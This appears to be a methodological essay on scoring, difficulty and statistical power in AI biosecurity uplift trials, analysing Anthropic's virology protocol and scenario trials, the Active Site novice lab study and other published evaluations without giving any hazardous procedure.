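Graders can remove some of the dependence between rubric lines by marking each step as if the earlier ones had been right, as mathematics examiners do when a pupil carries a wrong figure forward. This gives a fairer estimate of each line's difficulty but hides whether the whole procedure would work. Measuring both requires a second score that counts the errors that would make the procedure fail.

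### Anthropic's virology protocol trial

In the version of its virology protocol trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, PhD-level biologists wrote an end-to-end protocol for a demanding virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Graders scored the work against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, which are rubric lines where a single failure would make the whole procedure fail. Deloitte Consulting designed the trial and the rubric.

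Six participants had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times on its own, as an agent with a wider set of tools. Every participant had 16 hours, which the two AI-assisted groups could spread over three days.

The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, with a separate control arm of 11. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, though that group's mean isn't given in the text of the card. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

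Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the AI-assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the gates. The group averaged 4.3, well above that threshold.

The comparison between the two models is weaker than it looks. The mean of 6.6 for Opus 4.6 matches the figure Anthropic published in February, so Anthropic appears to have reused that group's results instead of recruiting both groups together. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to a model, and differences between the participants or the graders could explain part of the gap.

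The agent's five protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures (range three to five) and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used the same model. Five runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that the biologists added little to what the model could do alone. If so, the AI-assisted score mostly reflects how hard the task is for the model, and recruiting more skilled biologists might not have changed it much.

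### Points, gates and flawless protocols

Participants are much less likely to pass every gate than to pass any one of them. If they passed each of 18 gates independently 90% of the time, they would average 1.8 failures, exactly Anthropic's threshold, but only about 15% of their protocols (0.9^18) would pass every gate. For half of the protocols to pass every gate, participants would have to pass each one about 96% of the time.

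| Mean critical failures out of 18 | Chance of passing each gate | Expected share of flawless protocols |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6 group) | 63% | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview group) | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's threshold) | 90% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the gates are equally hard and independent, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose everyone passes 16 gates, but one person in ten passes each of the other two. The mean is still 1.8 failures, but 1% of protocols are flawless. If instead nine people in ten pass every gate and the tenth fails them all, the mean is again 1.8, but 90% are flawless. The mean number of failures is therefore a poor guide to how many protocols would work unless evaluators also report how the failures are distributed.

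The results of Anthropic's trial hint that its gates differ in difficulty. All five of the agent's protocols had between three and five failures, which would happen only about 8% of the time if the agent failed each gate independently at its average rate. Such similar counts would be more likely if the agent failed the same few gates every time, though an 8% probability is too high to rule out chance. Anthropic could publish how many gates nearly everyone failed without revealing which ones.

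Scoring the same task by total points, gates or complete success also gives three different measures of its difficulty. The Opus 4.6 group has published results for all three.

| Measure | Result for the Opus 4.6 group | Difficulty relative to the group's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 52% of the maximum | 0.1 logits easier |
| Gates | 63% passed | 0.5 logits easier |
| Flawless protocols | 0 of 10 | At least 0.8 logits harder |

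(The first two conversions are rough, since they treat every point or gate as equally hard. The third uses the upper end of the 95% interval for no successes in ten attempts, which is 31%.)

Complete success leaves the most headroom, but so few people achieve it that the measure has a floor effect. AI assistance could cut fatal errors by a third without producing one more flawless protocol. Points and gates both record partial improvement. Points leave more headroom, but a protocol can earn many points and still be useless. Points are the better main measure for evaluators who want to detect any AI benefit, and gates are better for those who want to know how close participants came to a workable protocol.

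Whether a task is scored by points or by critical failures can change how much a newer model appears to improve on an older one. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4 earned 50% of the points and averaged 8.4 critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 earned almost the same share of points, 52%, but averaged 6.6 critical failures.

Rubrics also give credit for thoroughness, which is different from competence. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one automated virology task, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview. It attributed the drop to the newer model's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn credit. An experienced biologist may also leave out steps that a colleague would take for granted, which would make the task look harder than it is for the people who know it best. Instructions that state how much detail graders expect would help,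 and a pilot interview can show whether a participant overlooked a missing step or thought it too obvious to write down.

Replacing the rubric with an overall judgement can change how models rank. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office-style knowledge work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists both a rubric score and an Elo rating, which is usually calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Elo rating of the five models listed but only the fourth-highest rubric score.

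### Changing the time allowed and the threshold

Anthropic has run the virology trial with several models and changed the number of days allowed. The internet-only scores in the table are the AI-assisted scores divided by the uplift ratios that Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.5 card. A dash marks a figure that the cards' text does not give.

| Model | Days allowed | Mean score with AI | Mean score, internet only | Mean critical failures with AI |
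|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 0.40 | 0.31 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first report | 4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, later report | 4 | 0.61 | – | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | – | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | – | – | 4.3 |

Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use it and the Opus 4.6 group had three. The extra day gave the Opus 4.5 group shorter sessions and more time between sessions to notice mistakes, so the Opus 4.6 group's worse results in the table may not mean that the model is worse.

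The control arms give a rough idea of how much extra time raises scores. The internet-only score was 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four, and Anthropic attributes the increase to the extra time. That is about 0.03 a day, which would account for a third of the 0.09 gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The estimate is crude, because the two control arms contained different people and an extra day might help AI users more or less than others, but it is enough to show that the two models' scores cannot be compared directly.

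Comparing each AI group with its own control arm is the right remedy, and Anthropic did this for the first three models. The uplift ratios were 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. However, these ratios have a ceiling because scores cannot exceed 1. With a control score of 0.34, the largest possible ratio is 2.9, and if better search engines raised the control score above 0.5, no AI system could double it. In logits, the gains are roughly 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4, so Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4 by more than the ratios suggest.

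Anthropic originally considered either an uplift ratio above 2 or an AI-assisted average below 4.5 critical failures an important sign of growing capability. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the uplift threshold. In February 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people meet when trying to carry out a protocol. Two months later, participants assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old threshold.

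The new threshold is easier to defend as a sign that people could write workable protocols. If the gates are equally hard and independent, about 15% of protocols are flawless at the new threshold of 1.8 average failures, compared with 0.6% at the old threshold of 4.5. But Anthropic could have kept both, because it had meant the old threshold to detect increasing capability, and a result can be an early warning long before most protocols work. Sampling error also matters. If individual counts had a standard deviation of two failures (an invented figure), the 95% margin for 12 people would be ±1.3, which would put the Mythos Preview group clearly above 1.8 but not clearly below 4.5.

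### Partial credit

Many rubric lines offer intermediate scores, so each has more than one difficulty. The partial-credit model, which the psychometrician Geoff Masters published in 1982, applies the Rasch model to each step up in score:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − d_k

P_k is the probability of scoring k, θ is again ability, and d_k is the difficulty of earning the kth point once the participant has earned the previous one. Suppose a two-point line has step difficulties of −1 and 1.5 logits.

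| Participant's ability (invented) | No points | One point | Two points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 23% | 63% | 14% | 0.91 |
| 1 logit | 8% | 57% | 35% | 1.27 |

Most people at either level earn at least partial credit on this rubric line, so it would look easy if graders recorded only whether someone had made a reasonable attempt. It would look hard if they gave credit only for a full answer. The partial-credit model uses all three outcomes (no credit, partial credit and full credit), so it gets more information about ability from each line than a pass-or-fail score does.

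It also needs more data. With twelve participants and three possible scores, an average of four participants get each score, and on many lines at least one score will go unused. Evaluators with so few participants can assume that the steps between scores are spaced the same way on every line, which leaves only one difficulty to estimate per line. They can also add the scores of closely linked lines and treat the total as a single item with several levels. This also removes the dependence among those lines, since the model no longer treats them as separate evidence.

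### Graders' strictness and agreement

Two graders can read the same protocol and disagree about what it deserves. Some of the disagreement is consistent, because one grader is stricter than the other. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates this strictness along with ability and difficulty:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − b − c − t_k

Here b is the difficulty of the line, c is the grader's severity and t_k is the extra difficulty of the kth step. Suppose an average grader would give a participant 48 of 96 equally hard points. A grader who is stricter by half a logit would give about 36, and a grader who is more lenient by half a logit would give about 60. These two graders differ by 1 logit, which is as large as the effect the trial is trying to detect if the AI benefit is 1 logit.

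Grader severity also affects thresholds. Protocols that average 1.8 critical failures with one panel would average 2.8 with a panel half a logit stricter. A figure of 1.8 therefore has the same meaning across trials only if the graders' standard stays the same.

The model can separate severity from difficulty only if graders mark some of the same protocols. If one grader marked all the AI-assisted protocols and another marked all the control protocols, no calculation could show whether low scores in the AI arm came from a strict grader or an unhelpful AI system. With four graders and 24 protocols, there are six possible pairs of graders, and both graders in a pair can mark the same four protocols. Each grader then reads 12 protocols, and the shared protocols connect all four graders. The graders shouldn't know which arm a protocol came from, although AI-written prose may reveal it.

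An evaluator who repeats a trial can include a few old protocols among the new ones to check whether the graders' standard has changed. Anthropic's average score for Opus 4.5 changed from 0.67 in one system card to 0.61 in the next, and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6. Neither card explains the changes, but regrading is one possibility. If the control score stayed at 0.34, the uplift ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.8, a bigger change than the original difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

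Not all disagreement is consistent, and for the rest evaluators need a measure of inter-rater agreement. The percentage of gates on which two graders agree is misleading, because graders who pass most gates will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Graders who are adequate for weak protocols can be inadequate for strong ones, because chance agreement rises as fewer gates fail. If two graders each fail 24% of gates, as in the Mythos Preview group, they would agree on about 64% of gates by chance, so actual agreement of 80% gives a moderate kappa of 0.45. If participants improved until each grader failed only 10% of gates, chance agreement would be 82%, and 80% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

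Grading errors also limit the best result that a gated task can record. If a grader correctly passes a sound gate 95% of the time, it would pass all 18 gates of a perfect protocol only 40% of the time. It would record an average of 0.9 failures, which is half of Anthropic's allowance of 1.8. If three such graders voted on each gate, the share of perfect protocols they recognised would rise to 88% if their mistakes were independent, but they would do no better than one grader if they had all learned the same mistaken rule.

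In its accounts of the virology trial, Anthropic does not report how many graders read each protocol or how often they agreed. Publishing those figures would reveal nothing hazardous, and without them readers cannot judge whether inconsistent grading alone could explain a difference of one or two failures between groups.

### Completion time

The time people take to finish also measures difficulty, and it can distinguish between tasks that everyone eventually completes. If seven of 12 participants finish within a 16-hour limit and five are still working, the average time of the seven understates how long the task takes. Evaluators can instead report the median, the time by which half of all participants had finished, or use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished attempt as taking at least 16 hours.

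Completion time is a poor measure of difficulty unless the quality of the work is also measured, because a participant who doesn't see the gaps in a protocol will finish early. A better approach is to save each participant's draft at fixed intervals and have graders mark the drafts in random order. If average scores rose from 0.30 after four hours to 0.50 after 12 and 0.51 after 16 (invented figures), more time would probably not have helped. If scores were still rising at the end, the time limit accounted for part of the difficulty. Drafts saved at the end of each day would also have helped Anthropic estimate how much its fourth day added to scores.

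Sometimes evaluators have only graders' estimates of how long a task would take. In an earlier version of the crop-disease exercise, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, six two-person teams each had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. If these estimates are right, AI saved the teams a great deal of time, but nobody did the work without AI. The estimates are only judgements of difficulty, and the highest is more than twice the lowest.

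### The catastrophic-scenario trial

Anthropic's catastrophic-scenario trial has no published count of points or gates, so its difficulty depends entirely on graders' judgement. The ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed scenario, and several external experts independently graded each scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable, and if the results had also differed from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard. The graders found technical gaps in the best submissions and considered the overall results consistent with those of previous models.

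A threshold that depends on the best plan becomes easier to reach as more people take part. If 5% of biologists could write a plan that satisfied the graders, the chance that at least one participant would do so is 23% with five participants, 40% with ten and 64% with 20. The threshold is also easier to reach if a plan needs only one grader's approval than if it needs every grader's. Evaluators should therefore fix the number of participants and the rule for combining graders' verdicts before the trial, as part of the threshold.

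In an earlier trial, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with doctorates into a group with AI assistance and a control group with only the internet. Participants had up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows, and several experts graded their reports. The AI group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Recording only complete success would therefore have shown no benefit from AI. The scenario trial with Mythos Preview had no control arm, so graders had to estimate the model's contribution by reading what people had written with it.

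The choice of grader matters as much as the scale. The specialists who probed Mythos 5 rated their own scenarios as largely feasible, whereas outside graders found critical gaps in every plan from the non-specialist teams in that model's scenario trial. Specialists may well write better plans, but people also tend to grade their own work more generously. These results can't separate the two explanations, but having the same outside graders mark both sets without knowing who wrote which would.

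*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, expresses concern that slow, subjectively graded evaluations will become impractical as models improve. It calls for more experts and new automated tests. More experts would reduce the effect of any one grader's severity, but not of errors that all the graders share, and automated tests can saturate quickly.

Later cards changed or omitted both trials. For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the individual participants in the scenario trial with five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. A team with three kinds of expertise is not comparable with a biologist working alone, so the task's difficulty changed even if the instructions did not. The card's list of evaluations omits the virology protocol trial. For Opus 5, in July, Anthropic ran only automated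 tests because it judged the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. Neither trial is in the table of evaluations that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 in September. Readers therefore cannot tell from these cards whether people using any of the three models would average fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

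## Setting how much room for improvement a task must leave

After estimating a task's difficulty, evaluators have to decide what difficulty to aim for. The best guide is the success rate in the control arm, which largely determines how many participants a trial needs to detect a given benefit from AI.

### The control arm's success rate

Suppose that access to an AI system triples the odds of success, a benefit of 1.1 logits. If half of the control arm succeeds, the odds rise from one to one to three to one, so 75% of the AI arm succeeds. If 90% of the control arm succeeds, the same benefit raises the rate only to 96.4%, and evaluators need a much larger trial to detect it. An approximate formula for the size of the trial is

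people per arm = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the benefit if it is real (80% power). It applies to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding an effect if AI makes no difference.

| Success without AI | Success with AI (odds tripled) | Gain in percentage points | People needed per arm |
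|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 174 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 97 |
| 25% | 50% | 25 | 55 |
| 37% | 64% | 27 | 51 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 55 |
| 75% | 90% | 15 | 97 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 236 |

The trial needs the fewest participants when the two arms' success rates are equally far from 50%, one above and one below. For a benefit of this size, the best control rate is about 37%. Evaluators don't have to hit it exactly, because any control rate between 20% and 60% requires at most 64 people per arm. An easy task requires more people than an equally extreme hard one (236 per arm at a 90% control rate, but 97 at 10%), because AI pushes success on the easy task even closer to 100%.

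Few biosecurity teams can recruit 55 biologists with doctorates for each arm. By the formula, a study with 12 per arm can reliably detect an effect only if AI raises success from 25% to 75%, a ninefold increase in the odds, and the formula underestimates the increase needed for groups this small.

Evaluators need far fewer participants when each person attempts more items. Suppose participants' abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit (an invented figure) and AI triples everyone's odds of passing an item. With one pass-or-fail item that 39% of the control arm can do, evaluators would need about 74 people per arm. If everyone attempted 20 such items and evaluators compared average scores, they would need about 16. With 50 items they would still need 14, because most of the remaining variation comes from differences between people. Twenty linked lines of one rubric would help less than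 20 separate items.

### The limit on uplift ratios

As in Anthropic's virology trial, an uplift ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the control score when the maximum score is 1. The largest possible ratio is 5 if the control arm scores 0.2 and 1.25 if it scores 0.8.

The control score affects the ratio well before it reaches that limit. When AI triples the odds of success, the ratio of the two success rates is 3 / (1 + 2p₁). That is 2.7 when 5% of the control arm succeeds, 1.5 when 50% does and 1.07 when 90% does. An evaluator who treats a doubling of the success rate as the sign of serious uplift would see one only if the control rate were 25% or lower. A team could therefore cross or miss that threshold by changing only the task. Evaluators who use a ratio should specify the control range for it, or state the threshold as an odds ratio.

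### A floor effect in the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which the control group's success rate was much lower than planned. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 novices 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only five of the 76 people in the control group, who had internet access but no AI, completed all three, as did four of the 77 who had both.

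The team had used pilot simulations to choose the size of the trial. It expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which roughly triples the odds of success. At those rates, 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power in a one-sided test for a benefit. At the control group's observed success rate, the trial had about 73% power to detect tripled odds and 36% to detect doubled odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

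| Task | Expected without AI | Observed without AI | Expected with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The simulations were nearly right about cell culture in the control arm but underestimated the difficulty of cloning by 1.8 logits and of virus production by 1.7. Only cell culture fits the claim in Active Site's own summary that success rates on individual tasks were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect. On a fourth task, measuring RNA, 7% of participants succeeded without AI and 10% with it, while on the pipetting warm-up the rates were 78% and 82%. Most of the individual tasks therefore had floor effects too, and the warm-up nearly had a ceiling effect.

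The same summary describes the chance of completing the sequence as the product of the chances on each task. Multiplying the three observed control rates gives 1.2%, far below the actual 6.6%. People who succeeded on one task were more likely to succeed on the others, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production. The planners had allowed for some of this correlation but misjudged how difficult the individual tasks were.

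Finer measures were more informative than the pass rate. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a model of each person's progress estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI had helped, depending on the task. Half of the AI arm had completed cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm. These results are weaker than they appear because the step-by-step analysis was exploratory and the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the sequence.

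Evaluators can learn little from the success rates about PhD-level biologists, many of whom would find pipetting and cell culture routine. The planning error is more relevant, because a pilot can estimate one part of a task well and be nearly two logits wrong about the next. An outcome that requires success on every part will then have a floor effect.

The effect of AI may not carry over to experts either. Models often gave the novices incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and the paper suggests that people with more knowledge could recognise such errors and ask better questions. Experts might benefit on a task where novices did not. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that employs one of the trial's senior authors, expects expert trials to be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in novel research is harder to define than success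 with an established protocol. METR recommends piloting designs for such trials now.

### A key paper and a smaller benefit

Computer-based tasks can also leave too little room for AI to help, even when control scores are well below the maximum. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten had no science background and answered shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most completed one long task, either with or without AI.

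The study's best-known result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about a 3.4-fold increase. Results differed widely between tasks.

| Task set | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
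| One coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – |

On the first two sets, scores without AI were near the minimum. The benefit of AI was still large enough to detect, but a smaller one might have been missed. If AI had raised the odds of success on the Virology Capabilities Test by half, the score would have risen only from 0.051 to 0.075, and detecting that change would have required more than 1,600 independent answers per arm. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by also counting how many selections separated each answer from the correct one, which gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.

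Long-Form Virology, a design task lasting up to 13 hours, was the only set on which novices with AI did not score higher than those without it. Participants in both arms received the published paper the task was based on and had two hours to study it before they started. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this meant participants had to interpret one paper rather than search the literature, and that this reduced how much AI could help.

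The explanation is plausible, but the scores are not enough to confirm it. With a control score of 0.582, the uplift ratio could not have exceeded 1.72, so even a perfect score in the AI arm would have fallen short of a threshold of 2. The AI arm still had plenty of room for a smaller improvement, but it scored slightly lower than the control arm. AI may have been of little use for the rest of the task, or chance may have hidden a modest benefit, since only about 15 people attempted the task.

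The instructions also omitted a requirement that accounted for three of the ten criteria in the last part, so graders scored people on the other seven. This makes comparisons with the AI systems' own scores unreliable. Both arms received the same instructions, so the omission does not explain the lack of a gap between them. To find out how much the paper mattered, evaluators could give it to half of each arm and see whether AI helped more among participants who didn't have it.

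### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

To choose a target difficulty, evaluators first need to decide the smallest benefit that would change a decision. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set this limit in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. In their study, run by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range, both when people started with AI and when they used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Only the radiological results met this rule.

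The rule makes it hard for evaluators to decide afterwards that a tiny effect was important, but a gain of 10% of the scale does not always represent the same amount of help. If the measure is a success rate, a rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while a rise from 5% to 15% multiplies them by 3.4. If the control arm's success rate is above 90%, a 10-point rise is impossible.

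Evaluators also need to plan for an effect larger than the cut-off. If the true benefit on a measure is exactly at the cut-off of 10% of the scale, the observed benefit will fall below it by chance about half the time, however many people take part. A team that wants to detect a benefit of that size should use a lower cut-off or require only that the confidence interval include 10%.

An early OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students shows why an effect is hard to judge without the control score. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, quotes the main results: on a 10-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by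 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students.

That summary gives the gains without the control averages, so it does not show whether there was a ceiling or floor effect. The control average matters because, if the score is treated as a share of ten points, a rise of 0.88 from 5 is about 0.4 logits, while the same rise from 8.5 is about 1.0. The experts' larger gain could mean that they used GPT-4 better, or that the students' scores fell on a part of the scale where points were harder to earn.

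The experts' gain of 0.88 points is also just under 10% of the scale, so it would have narrowly missed the later framework's cut-off. If each arm had 25 experts and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the 95% margin of error on the gain would be ±1.1 points, and the trial would have been too small to distinguish that gain from no gain.

### From pilot results to a target range

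For a pass-or-fail task, a control success rate of 20% to 60% is a reasonable target if AI might triple the odds of success. This range applies to the kind of biologist who will take part in the main study. If half the participants are specialists, evaluators need separate rates for specialists and generalists.

Running the AI system alone on each draft task is also worthwhile. If the model almost never succeeds, it may not help people much, and the task will not be useful even if the control arm's success rate leaves room for improvement. However, the model's own score is only a rough guide to the AI arm's. On a molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with AI averaged 0.253.

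Evaluators should plan the trial around the pilot's whole confidence interval. If five of 12 pilot participants succeed, the estimated success rate is 42%, and a trial would need 51 people per arm to detect tripled odds at that rate. But the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 72%, and the trial would need 72 people per arm if the true rate is 15% and 87 if it is 72%. If the team can recruit only 51 per arm, it should pilot the task on more people or add items before it commits to the trial.

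Mixing item difficulties protects against a badly wrong pilot, but it has a drawback. The table compares a test whose items all had a 50% success rate in the pilot with one split equally among items at that level, 2 logits easier and 2 logits harder. The comparison assumes that AI triples the odds of success in every case.

| Actual difficulty | Gain if all items have the same difficulty | Gain with three levels of difficulty |
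|---|---|---|
| As the pilot estimated | 25 points | 17 points |
| 1.8 logits harder | 19 points | 16 points |
| 3 logits harder | 8 points | 12 points |

An error of 1.8 logits, like the one for cloning in the Active Site trial, is too small to make the mixed test better on average. Evaluators who trust their pilot should therefore keep most items in the target range, with a few easier and harder ones in case the pilot was wrong. The mixed test is also useful because evaluators may need the easier items for generalists and the harder ones for the next generation of models.

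Evaluators have to set the rule for dropping or hardening items before the main trial. Suppose that AI has no effect and that everyone has a 60% chance of success on every item. Ten control participants attempt each item, and afterwards the evaluators discard any that at least eight of them solved, judging it too easy. The control arm will average about 55% on the remaining items, because the rule removed the items on which it was lucky. The AI arm will still average 60%, so AI will appear to improve performance by almost 5 percentage points.

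A suitable rule would specify which items evaluators will drop or revise after the pilot, how many people they will have try the revised versions, and what they will do if a problem appears later. On the second day of its trial, for example, Active Site added a lower pass mark for pipetting so that more people could move on. After the trial, it cut the yield required for virus production to a fifth, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. It made this change before learning which participants had used AI, so it could not have chosen the new mark to favour one arm. A full rehearsal by staff might have revealed the shortage earlier.

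### Ways of making a task harder

If a task is too easy, evaluators commonly make it harder by allowing less time, providing less reference material, adding steps or scoring more strictly. Which change they choose affects how much AI appears to help.

| Change | Likely effect on measured uplift | Effect on realism |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | Rises if AI mainly saves time | Good if the people in the threat scenario are also short of time, poor if they could take months |
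| Less reference material | Rises if AI can supply what is missing | Poor if the material is easy to find online |
| More steps | Rises if AI helps with every step, falls if it helps with only a few | Often good, since real projects have many steps |
| Stricter scoring | Depends on whether AI helps people meet the extra requirement | Good if the requirement affects whether the work would succeed, poor if it concerns presentation |

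A time limit can turn a difference in speed into a difference in success. In the Active Site trial, a shorter study would have ended before many participants completed cell culture, and more of the control arm than the AI arm was still working after a month. In a much longer study, more of the control arm might have caught up. An evaluator who shortens a task to leave room for improvement should not take the resulting uplift as evidence that unaided biologists could never complete it.

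Removing reference material has a similar effect, because the control arm has to find or remember what AI can provide immediately. Withholding the paper from participants in Long-Form Virology would have been fairly realistic, because finding it is part of the real problem. Blocking a well-known textbook would be much less realistic. Active Site made its tasks harder by giving objectives without protocols and requiring participants to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Someone working without a supervisor would face the same difficulty.

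Adding steps to a task can make AI's benefit easier or harder to detect, depending on how many of the steps AI helps with. Suppose 60% of people can do a step without AI, and AI triples the odds of success. An evaluator would need about 64 people per arm to detect the benefit on that step alone. If the task has three such steps and AI helps equally with each, the rate of complete success rises from 22% to 55%, and 30 people per arm would be enough. If AI helps with only one of the three, complete success rises only from 22% to 29%, and the evaluator would need about 480 per arm. These figures assume that success on one step does not affect the next. Longer tasks are realistic, but evaluators who use them may miss AI's benefit unless they also score each step separately.

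Stricter scoring is the easiest change to make, because evaluators can apply it without altering the task, but it is also the easiest to misuse. Requiring every selection in a multiple-choice question to be right makes the question harder for everyone, but some of the extra failures will come from misreading and carelessness. An additional requirement is worth including if an independent expert agrees that work that doesn't meet it would not succeed. Otherwise, it lowers scores and leaves more room for improvement without testing more of the skill that evaluators care about.

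### Where to set the human bar

Baseline studies have no control arm, so evaluators have to choose which human score an AI system must beat. ProtocolQA, a benchmark of questions about laboratory protocols, has an expert baseline of 54%. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of expert scores for TroubleshootingBench, its own test of how well models diagnose problems with experiments. Anthropic's higher threshold on the Dyno design task is the best human performer's score.

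Average expert performance is a suitable standard for judging whether a model could replace a typical expert. The 80th percentile represents a strong expert, and the best performer is closer to the scarce specialist whom Anthropic's CB-2 threshold now describes. These standards can differ widely. If experts averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (invented for illustration) and their scores followed a bell curve, the 80th percentile would be 64%. The best of 12 experts would score about 74% on average, and the best of 57 about 82%.

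The best-performer bar therefore rises as evaluators recruit more people, even though experts in general have not improved. The top score also partly reflects luck. If 12 equally able experts each had a 54% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, the best of them would still score about 65%. Evaluators could check for this by retesting the top scorers on a second set of questions and using the average of their new scores.

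Percentiles are less sensitive to one exceptional result but remain uncertain in small samples. The third-best of 12 experts is a natural estimate of the 80th percentile, but that person could rank anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of all experts. A model that narrowly outscores that person may be better than a strong expert or only slightly better than an average one.

Working conditions matter as much as the choice of percentile. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI scored 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts scored 0.222. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to 90. The novices might still have scored higher with equal time, but the experts would probably have done better with 90 minutes. Evaluators who compare AI-assisted participants with experts should give both groups the same time limit, or at least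 check in a pilot whether experts improve with more time.

### Losing headroom as models improve

A task that leaves enough room for improvement for one model may leave too little for the next. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations", meaning it scored too high for them to measure further progress. Its score of 0.81 on the automated virology task left less than a fifth of the scale for later models. With fewer objective results, Anthropic gave more weight to performance trends and reports from its own staff, which it acknowledged were less certain evidence.

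The same thing happens to criteria based on expert judgement. In one test, Gupta and colleagues checked whether experts rated at least 10% of a model's conversations as equal to instruction from an experienced teacher with a doctorate. The model passed in all four domains, with rates from 19% to 69%. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction had become a baseline capability and no longer distinguished one domain from another. They expect that evaluators will need to recalibrate rubrics, thresholds and scenarios as models improve.

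In an uplift trial, evaluators can help keep the control arm's score from rising by limiting its tools. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could have achieved with tools available in 2023, so improvements in AI-assisted search should not make the control arm's task easier. This keeps the comparison stable, but the measured uplift includes several years of AI progress, so it does not show what the newest model adds to the models people can already use.

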